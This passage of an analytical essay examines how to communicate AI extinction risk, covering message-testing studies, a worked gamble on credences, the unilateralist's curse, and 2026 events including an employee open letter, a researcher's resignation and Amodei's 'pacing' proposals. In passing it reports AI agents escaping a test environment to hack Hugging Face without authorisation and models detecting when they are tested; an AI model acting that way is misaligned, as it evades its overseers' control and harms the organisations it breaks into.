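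The most useful objection concerned the word "obvious". A commenter who has given talks on AI risk agreed that nobody should seem ashamed of a belief, but thought speakers should adapt to whether the audience already agrees, already disagrees or has never considered the matter. If a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to voice their doubts. The commenter suggested stating concerns plainly while marking which ones are harder to accept. For example, it is easier to persuade somebody that AI will be very important than that an AI system might want to take what people own. Soares agreed, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend to find something obvious.

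With that correction, much of the advice works at lower credences. "I think there is a one in ten chance that this kills everyone" is alarming, and someone who believes it doesn't need to exaggerate the probability or talk about a smaller worry instead. The appeal to authority works better for someone whose credence is 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, than for Soares. An official who checks what experts believe will find that their views support concern, but that few of them share the near-certainty in the book's title.

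Some of the advice is harder to apply for someone who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10%. Soares suspects that people who talk about engineered diseases are often avoiding the subject of superintelligence. But someone at 10% may really fear engineered diseases most, and would then be speaking frankly by talking about them.

The other part is the demand that companies stop. One commenter said that, at a credence of 25%, he could see many possible worlds in which a coalition for stopping makes matters much worse, so he couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without specifying how. He loosely compared making such a demand to the Iranian left's confident calls for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Another commenter replied that many people with such reservations still wish development would stop, but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. The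 first commenter agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake and said he now tries to state both the wish and the reservation.

### Why a pessimist may gamble

The commenter at 25% worried about an act that might backfire. A pessimist can have good reason to take that risk, as an invented example shows. Its numbers don't come from Soares, Yudkowsky or anyone else discussed here.

Suppose a bold act has a 20% chance of succeeding and multiplying the odds of human survival by 4.75, and an 80% chance of failing and multiplying them by 0.39. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival starts with odds of 1 to 19. Success would raise the chance of survival to 20%, and failure would lower it to about 2%. The expected chance of survival is 5.6%, slightly better than the 5% from doing nothing.

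Someone who gives humanity a 90% chance of survival starts with odds of 9 to 1. For them, success would raise that chance to only 97.7%, while failure would lower it to 77.8%. The average is about 82%, so the same act lowers that chance by eight percentage points on average.

| Credence in extinction | Chance of survival without the act | Average chance of survival with it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5.6% |
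| 60% | 40% | 32% |
| 25% | 75% | 62% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 98% | 96% |

Failure can take away at most the pessimist's five remaining points, whereas success can add fifteen. The break-even credence is about 88.5%, so the gamble makes sense only for people who are nearly certain of disaster. The two people from the opening puzzle, at 2% and 60%, should both refuse it.

The result also depends on measuring changes in the chance of survival in percentage points. On average, the gamble lowers the log-odds of survival by 0.44, whatever the starting point. A pessimist who took Yudkowsky's advice about log-odds to mean averaging them over the possible results would therefore refuse the gamble at every credence.

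If Soares remembers his advice correctly, an SB 1047 openly focused on extinction would have been a gamble of roughly this kind. It would have been less likely to pass, but it might have changed what politicians were willing to discuss. Soares is also confident that listeners respond well to frankness, which is a separate argument for it. If he is right, people who put the chance of extinction at 10% should be blunt too.

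### Acting alone on a risk that everyone shares

Nobody can take this gamble only for themselves. If the pessimist acts, the optimist's chance of survival also falls, from 90% to 82% by the optimist's own estimate. Each might say the other's starting estimate is wrong, but neither can prove it in time.

The problem gets worse with more people. If any one of a hundred people could carry out the act, and their median credence is 10%, it takes only one person with a credence above 88.5% for the act to happen, even if the other ninety-nine think it a terrible idea. The decision falls to whoever has the highest credence, and that person is more likely than the others to have made an error. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

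The same reasoning applies to AI companies, where the most optimistic person decides. A company whose leaders put the risk at 1% can build a system that most other people would consider far too dangerous. Soares and Yudkowsky object to this, so they can't easily claim a general right to act alone on their own estimate.

A rule against ever acting alone would be too strict, though, because it would prohibit every early warning that most experts reject. Acts also differ in how much they impose on others. A book can't halt AI development unless many people find it convincing, and critics can answer it, whereas sabotage would give nobody else a say. But even a book can affect people who never agreed to it. If the public tires of extreme warnings, it may stop listening to moderate ones, and a false alarm would then hurt every campaigner.

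The pessimist and the optimist can sometimes bargain. Suppose a joint campaign for better safety tests would certainly multiply the odds of survival by 1.2, but needs both of them to take part. The campaign would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 5.9% by the pessimist's estimate, which beats the 5.6% from the gamble, and from 90% to 91.5% by the optimist's. If the optimist offers to help on condition that the pessimist gives up the gamble, both should accept the deal, without having to agree about p(doom) first.

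### What extinction messages do to listeners

Whether blunt warnings are a gamble depends on how people react to them. Soares helped measure this at the Harvard event mentioned earlier, a March 2026 talk about the book. He spoke for 13 minutes, then joined a longer conversation in which a physicist, Greg Kestin, raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

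People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The survey also tested a discussion that included objections, so we can't tell from it what a bare warning would do.

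Randomised experiments are better evidence, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run online with 10,800 participants. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems. This removes one common reason for keeping quiet about extinction, though people get far less exposure to the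 idea from a headline than from a book.

Raising concern is easier than getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

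This method measures only relative preference, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all six would have moved people. The study also had no message-free control group. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by *terror management theory*, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them or by clinging to their existing beliefs. They think that a phrase as stark as the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book may therefore catch people's attention and then lose it. The theory has weaker support than they suggest. In 2022 the Many Labs 4 project repeated one of its classic experiments in 21 laboratories and found little or no effect.

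A British trial supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index doesn't show how many extra signatures each text produced, so the scores don't mean that extinction is a seventh as persuasive as the environment. The group's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight conditions per country. If the British trial kept to that, each text had about 430 readers, enough to detect fairly large differences.

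The entrepreneur's essay supports these results by comparing a protest with a petition. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to the extinction message because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, and a town can block a building much more easily than anyone can halt a global industry.

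The essay also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which has two co-authors who work at Seismic, describes this concern as steady at around 60%. The apparent fall may come from comparing differently worded questions.

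Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction does little to make it a top political issue for voters. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% of all voters held the first view without the second. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

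*Beliefs about the end of humanity* found, across five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, that people who are asked directly about preventing human extinction consider it a priority that deserves far more resources. The median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at just 5%.

A real incident may persuade people better than an expert's warning. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's system escaping from its test environment and hacking the company Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related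 findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing catastrophe as fearmongering. Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not explain all of the change.

These results cast some doubt on Soares's advice to speak with the authority of famous experts. There is even less evidence about trust. Neither the Harvard survey nor the American ranking of messages measured whether people trusted the speaker more or less afterwards, which we would need to know to estimate the harm done by a warning that fails.

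### Has blunt campaigning failed with policymakers?

In early 2026, Shapira interviewed Noah Smith, an economist and popular blogger, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Smith said that Shapira and Yudkowsky's record of getting policymakers to improve AI safety was "nil", because they talked to Washington as if it were an internet forum for people who already think about AI risk. He said this approach makes things worse.

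Smith had previously put extinction at 0.1% and the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%, but he now gave roughly 10% for either one. He arrived at 10% partly by arguing with chatbots until they raised their own estimates from 1.5%, so the figure deserves little weight. Watching what AI agents could do had convinced him that somebody might order one to make and release a deadly virus. He still found Yudkowsky's scenario of a hostile superintelligence very unlikely, and complained that it had kept him from considering more realistic ones. The blunt warning seems to have delayed agreement, at least in his case.

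"Nil" was too harsh even then if support from politicians counts. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group that warns openly about extinction, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. Smith has a stronger case if only laws count. The same essay describes a stalled AI bill in Britain, delayed and reduced rules in the European Union, and federal policy in the United States that removed barriers for the industry.

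Campaigners have since put more effort into reaching the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that advocates who had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on elite institutions were now paying video creators. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. By the autumn of 2026, laboratory staff were issuing warnings of their own, and Senator Sanders had proposed his conditional ban on superintelligence. His proposal is much closer to what MIRI wants than anything under consideration when SB 1047 failed, but no such ban has become law.

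It is hard to say how much of the change is due to frank campaigning. In 2025 a commenter on Soares's essay argued that opinion in Washington was shifting almost entirely because AI was becoming more capable. Soares answered that officials had been receptive before the most striking advances, and that people who showed them worrying experiments and spoke bluntly had made them readier to change their minds. The 2026 focus groups fit both accounts, since the Hugging Face incident persuaded people, but someone had to explain it to those who had never heard of it.

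Those groups also supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, but no ban. An advocate at 10% who wants measures like these may therefore be able to win them by talking honestly about jobs, children and recent accidents, with extinction as one concern among several. But Soares and Yudkowsky want to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, and it is hard to see how they could ask for that without explaining that they expect it to kill everyone.

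## A resignation, a stated 10% and an open letter in 2026

Soares and Yudkowsky criticise the AI companies from outside. The companies' own employees can describe what they see at work, but they have jobs to lose and help build the systems that worry them. In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than 1,100 of these employees signed an open letter, one resigned in protest, and one publicly stated a probability of extinction and kept his job.

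### What the employees said

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, because companies may soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that work. An early copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

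The letter made a mild request. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. They also didn't have to endorse a particular view of the risks. The statement doesn't use the word "extinction", so both people from the opening puzzle, with credences of 2% and 60%, could have signed it, as could somebody who worries only about cyberattacks.

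Signing also turned out to carry little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and an employee has little to fear from signing something that the chief executive has signed too. But low-risk signatures can still be useful in large numbers. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows what the others think and knows that the others know it. An employee who privately wants a slowdown may speak up more readily after learning that a thousand colleagues at least want the option.

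Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

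Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories to slow down. But he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He told CNN that today's models can't cause human extinction and that the danger would come once AI systems could improve themselves, TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje* reports.

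Evan Hubinger replied on Wednesday. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was also 10%, but for a broader outcome and with no time limit. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, a hundred times the annual risk British regulators tolerate from an industrial hazard.

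These statements don't show whether Coxon, who resigned, was more worried than Hubinger, who stayed. Coxon described what people in the industry believed, while Hubinger gave only a lower bound on his own estimate, which would be true whether he thought 11% or 60%.

### Why one person leaves and another stays

In Mills (2026), *Scoop*, an Axios interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would later force it to cut corners. He had also found models harder to monitor, since they can now detect when people are testing them. He had earlier assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. These reasons partly concern what other people will do, and someone could come to share them without changing their p(doom)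 very much.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, defends building AI as a way to make it safer. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company can therefore lower the total risk by inventing good safety practices and getting its competitors to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when researchers choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

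The argument works only if Anthropic reduces the risk more by making its competitors careful than it increases the risk by making them hurry. Amodei admits that a company has the most influence on the others when it is ahead, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, though nobody can compare that record with what would have happened if the company had never been founded.

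Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. He called this a "hubristic gamble". Amodei denies that the strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but says authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be made safe, which implies a threshold credence, but he doesn't give a number.

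Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, presents Hubinger as someone who finds this reasoning good enough to justify continuing his work. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best fits that interpretation but doesn't confirm it.

Whatever their reasons, people in these jobs should consider *replaceability*, which is how much of their work somebody else would do if they left. Two people with the same credence can differ in whether they should resign if one is easier to replace. Suppose, in an invented example that isn't about Coxon or Hubinger, that a safety researcher's work would remove 30 billionths of the risk of extinction, and a replacement would do 80% of that work. Leaving would then give up 6 billionths. If the resignation drew enough attention to remove 4 billionths more than speaking out from inside would, resigning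 would do more harm than good at any credence, because the 6 and the 4 are both fractions of the same risk.

Suppose that a colleague who trains models contributes nothing to safety. The colleague gives up no safety work by leaving and still gains the 4 billionths, which would save 32 lives if disaster were otherwise certain. If the colleague, like the employee in the earlier resignation example, would leave to save two lives but not fewer, the threshold credence is about 6%. So whether the colleague should resign depends on their credence, but resigning isn't a good idea for the safety researcher at any credence.

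The colleague's work may also raise the risk, which is another reason to leave. A friend once tried to talk Coxon out of working on pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but Coxon stayed in it at the time. Like the risk that a campaign backfires, this reason should matter most to people with low credences. It matters less if a replacement would soon do the same work.

Safety researchers can't be sure that their work helps either, because better techniques could encourage riskier releases, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If they do, the example's figure of 30 billionths would be lower, and resigning might become the better choice.

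If the most worried employees resign, less worried people will decide whether to start a dangerous training run. How much a resignation harms safety work depends on the person's position. Hubinger leads a team working on the problem that he says nobody has solved. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and worked on something else, so his departure probably did little harm to the company's safety effort.

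People can also leave an AI company and continue to work on safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two weeks later Amodei said that outside evaluators such as METR should have permanent access to AI companies, so someone who makes that move might end up working inside one again as an evaluator.

### What a costly act can prove

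When an employee warns about AI, listeners may wonder whether the employee means it. A *costly signal* is an act that helps to settle such doubts because few people would perform it if they weren't sincere. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. (He still has equity in OpenAI. But he criticised OpenAI as well, so if his warning hurt the industry, it hurt his own holdings.)

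An action that requires more sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of sincerity. Suppose a listener thinks there is only a 20% chance that an employee who talks about extinction is sincere. If 5% of sincere employees would resign in protest but only 0.1% of insincere ones would, a resignation should raise the listener's estimate to 93%. If 80% of sincere employees and 30% of insincere ones would sign a mild letter, a signature alone should raise the estimate from 20% to only 40%.

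The first of these results depends on how much an employee gives up by resigning. In his newsletter Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz points out that critics of AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though he adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. If such rewards tempted 1% of insincere employees to resign, rather than 0.1%, the listener should end up at only 56%.

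Even a perfectly convincing sacrifice proves only that a person believes something, not that the belief is true or how strongly the person holds it. In the example of the colleague who trains models, a resignation would reveal a credence above 6%, but that credence could be 10% or 95%. Hubinger gave up less, but his post was useful because it stated a number and came from someone whose job is aligning AI systems.

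Neither explanation fully accounts for the size of the reaction. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compares Coxon's first post, which had 169 million views by 13 September, with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. In paddo's view, the difference came from the replies, in which senior people who still worked at the companies agreed with Coxon.

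That is plausible, but several other things were different. Coxon had sought advice from members of the AI safety community after deciding to leave, and a network of researchers at nonprofits quickly spread his posts. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive ready 18 minutes before they went up. The public had also just spent a summer hearing about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. Nobody can tell how far the posts would have spread without Hubinger.

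### The charge of spreading fear

On 13 September the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill confessed to an old prank. As a first-year student, he and some friends ran into a room full of people writing term papers and shouted that a computer virus was spreading. People pulled out cables, lost their work and ran. When the pranksters tried to explain that there was no virus, some didn't believe them. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, argues that technologists who talk about extinction are abusing the public's trust in a similar way, and that fear spreads much faster than any evidence that follows it. (He attributes the 10% to Coxon as well as to Hubinger, but the figure was Hubinger's.)

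Cantrill knew that his virus didn't exist, but he accepts that Coxon's fear is probably real, so the story illustrates how audiences behave better than it illustrates what Coxon and Hubinger did. His more substantial complaint is that they don't explain how the disaster would happen. Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and engineered diseases without elaborating, and he isn't an expert on either. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, says that engineering takes more than intelligence, and that AI can act in the physical world only as far as people let it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents did things nobody had authorised, which is some evidence against relying on that limit, although they acted only on computers.

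He also warns that people come to treat the number of frightened experts as evidence in itself. He is right to be suspicious, because if a thousand engineers got their fear from the same few books and conversations, their views are not a thousand independent estimates. Coxon himself read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. But he and the others have also watched the systems at work, which gives them evidence of a different kind.

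In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, published a day later, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected specifically to the percentage. When a company's head of alignment science says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Gold says it is neither, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He thinks insiders should warn people and explain what could go wrong without giving numbers.

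One BBC presenter's reaction supports his point about how listeners hear such figures. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was not unreasonable, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god". The article also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that the news treats people in the industry as the experts and pays much less attention to their critics.

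But without a number, "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another, and a person deciding whether to campaign may need to know which. A speaker who gives a figure could avoid most of the confusion by saying that it is a personal judgement and explaining what event and period it covers and what would change it. Hubinger did part of this by writing "I personally think" and giving a time span.

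Some critics had more mixed reactions. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the insiders' percentages to late-night student talk, but doesn't dismiss the warning. Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about AI, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disconcerting.

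Somebody may also take a warning as a reason for violence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had told podcast reporters beforehand that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that apocalyptic language makes people more willing to support extreme acts. One attack can't show how often this happens, and millions of people have heard the same warnings without hurting anyone. Still, this harm differs from the harm of false alarms described earlier, because even correct warnings could provoke violence.

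### The suspicion of marketing

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that AI companies have talked about the dangers of their own products, and that sceptics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied in his posts that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that, if anything, executives play it down.

Kantrowitz, who considers the percentages guesswork, gives a better reason to doubt the marketing theory, which is that the warnings threaten the companies' revenue. Politicians used them to call for hearings and pauses when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and were preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that if this was marketing, it was a massive failure. He offers no figures for lost sales or delayed investment, so his argument is only about what the warnings could do, but it makes a deliberate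 campaign by the companies hard to believe.

It doesn't answer the separate suspicion that established companies want rules that suit them. Some supporters of faster AI development see Coxon's resignation as part of a plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies. A slower race could hurt the whole industry and still help the company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A person can fully share Coxon's and Hubinger's fears and still agree with Karpf about this.

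### What happened next, and why

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but that this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits with their governments' help, and that those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

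Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the reasoning behind the surgical pause described earlier.

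The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo points out that they agree more about the danger than about the remedy, since Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary.

Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

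One resignation probably did not change the industry's position in four days. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, the growing use of AI to build better AI and the Hugging Face attack, and Coxon's resignation is not one of them. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Hadas Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that Amodei had signed the July letter and that Altman suggested on the day it came out that companies might have to pace development.

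The Hugging Face attack may therefore explain much of what the letter, the resignation and the essay have in common. Coxon himself said the attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He may still have affected when the essay appeared, how much attention it got, or how quickly Altman and Musk replied, and any of these could matter in politics.

Governments reacted in different ways. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the employees' warnings on 9 September and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he had been drafting a pause bill before Coxon resigned. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public, dates from July and was a response to the Hugging Face attack. A British government spokesperson said that the country's AI Security Institute would keep testing the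 most advanced models. President Trump said that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

By the end of September, however, the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures followed Coxon's warning, Amodei's essay and several more weeks of news about misbehaving AI systems, so their timing alone can't show which of the three mattered.

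In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and give governments a way to control the pace of the most advanced development. This partly answers Karpf, because outsiders would also judge the companies. But Amodei still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, so Anthropic supported Coxon's temporary ban no more than it had when he left the company.

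## When the probability cannot be trusted: Gowers, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Unlike Hubinger, who gave a lower bound for the risk, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers didn't know how worried to be. He still accepted when Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician, asked him in 2026 to advise a new institute on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers explains that he isn't an expert and was less concerned than Tsimerman, but wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem because so much was at stake.

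Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that summer and immediately announced that he was giving up research to work on AI safety. He admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good than better mathematics, but he thinks the problem needs everyone's help. Gowers supports this by calculating that if mathematicians can lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they save more than eight million lives in expectation.

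That is a thousandth of the world's population, whatever the baseline risk. The calculation therefore suits someone who can't estimate the risk, but it assumes a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, and the size of the reduction is just as hard to estimate. A tenth of a point is 1,000 microdooms. In the research models described earlier, one career averts 49, 10 or 0.01 microdooms, so the reduction would take about 20, 100 or 100,000 mathematicians.

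Gowers had put off thinking about the subject for fear of what he might conclude. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that it turned its readers into vegetarians.

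Not knowing the probability spared him effort but did not make his grandson any safer. If he would have acted at 30%, the possibility that the evidence supported 30% was a reason to look at it. Joining an advisory panel is justified at a much lower probability than the upheaval he dreaded, so he could sensibly accept a seat while undecided.

Gowers has since read Soares and Yudkowsky's book, in a day, and found it better than he expected. He now thinks his old objections were the ones everybody thinks of first, and that specialists have long had answers to them. He had raised them with Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025. The recording was never released, and he suspects this was because his arguments were too basic. He asks readers to learn the standard replies before dismissing the risk, but doesn't ask them to adopt any particular view of it.

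### Where the numbers come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) at Princeton. They argue that nobody has a way of working out a trustworthy probability. If they are right, reading more won't produce one. They reissued the essay in 2026, when p(doom) was widely covered in the news, and said the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

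Most estimates of risk come from records of similar events. An insurer uses the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a *reference class*, to predict how likely a driver is to crash. Choosing the class always takes judgement, and political forecasters get by with cases that are only loosely similar. Someone wondering in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations, or at countries that had left international agreements. For AI extinction, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

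A good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI, where the danger depends on future inventions and political decisions.

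That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of the top quarter of AI experts were at least 100 times those of the bottom quarter of superforecasters, even after months of trying to persuade one another. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist at 15%, which is about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

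Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not make a forecaster's estimate of AI extinction risk trustworthy, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI extinction and ordinary scoring rules barely penalise a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score on one common rule.

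Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration from the evidence. If the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 2,000 events and those forecasts were right, about 20 of the events would happen. In their own set-up only about ten would, and luck alone would produce so large a shortfall about once in a hundred tries, so a simple count would reveal the exaggeration. But nobody has 2,000 events comparable to extinction to count, so the argument about reference classes matters most there.

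Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

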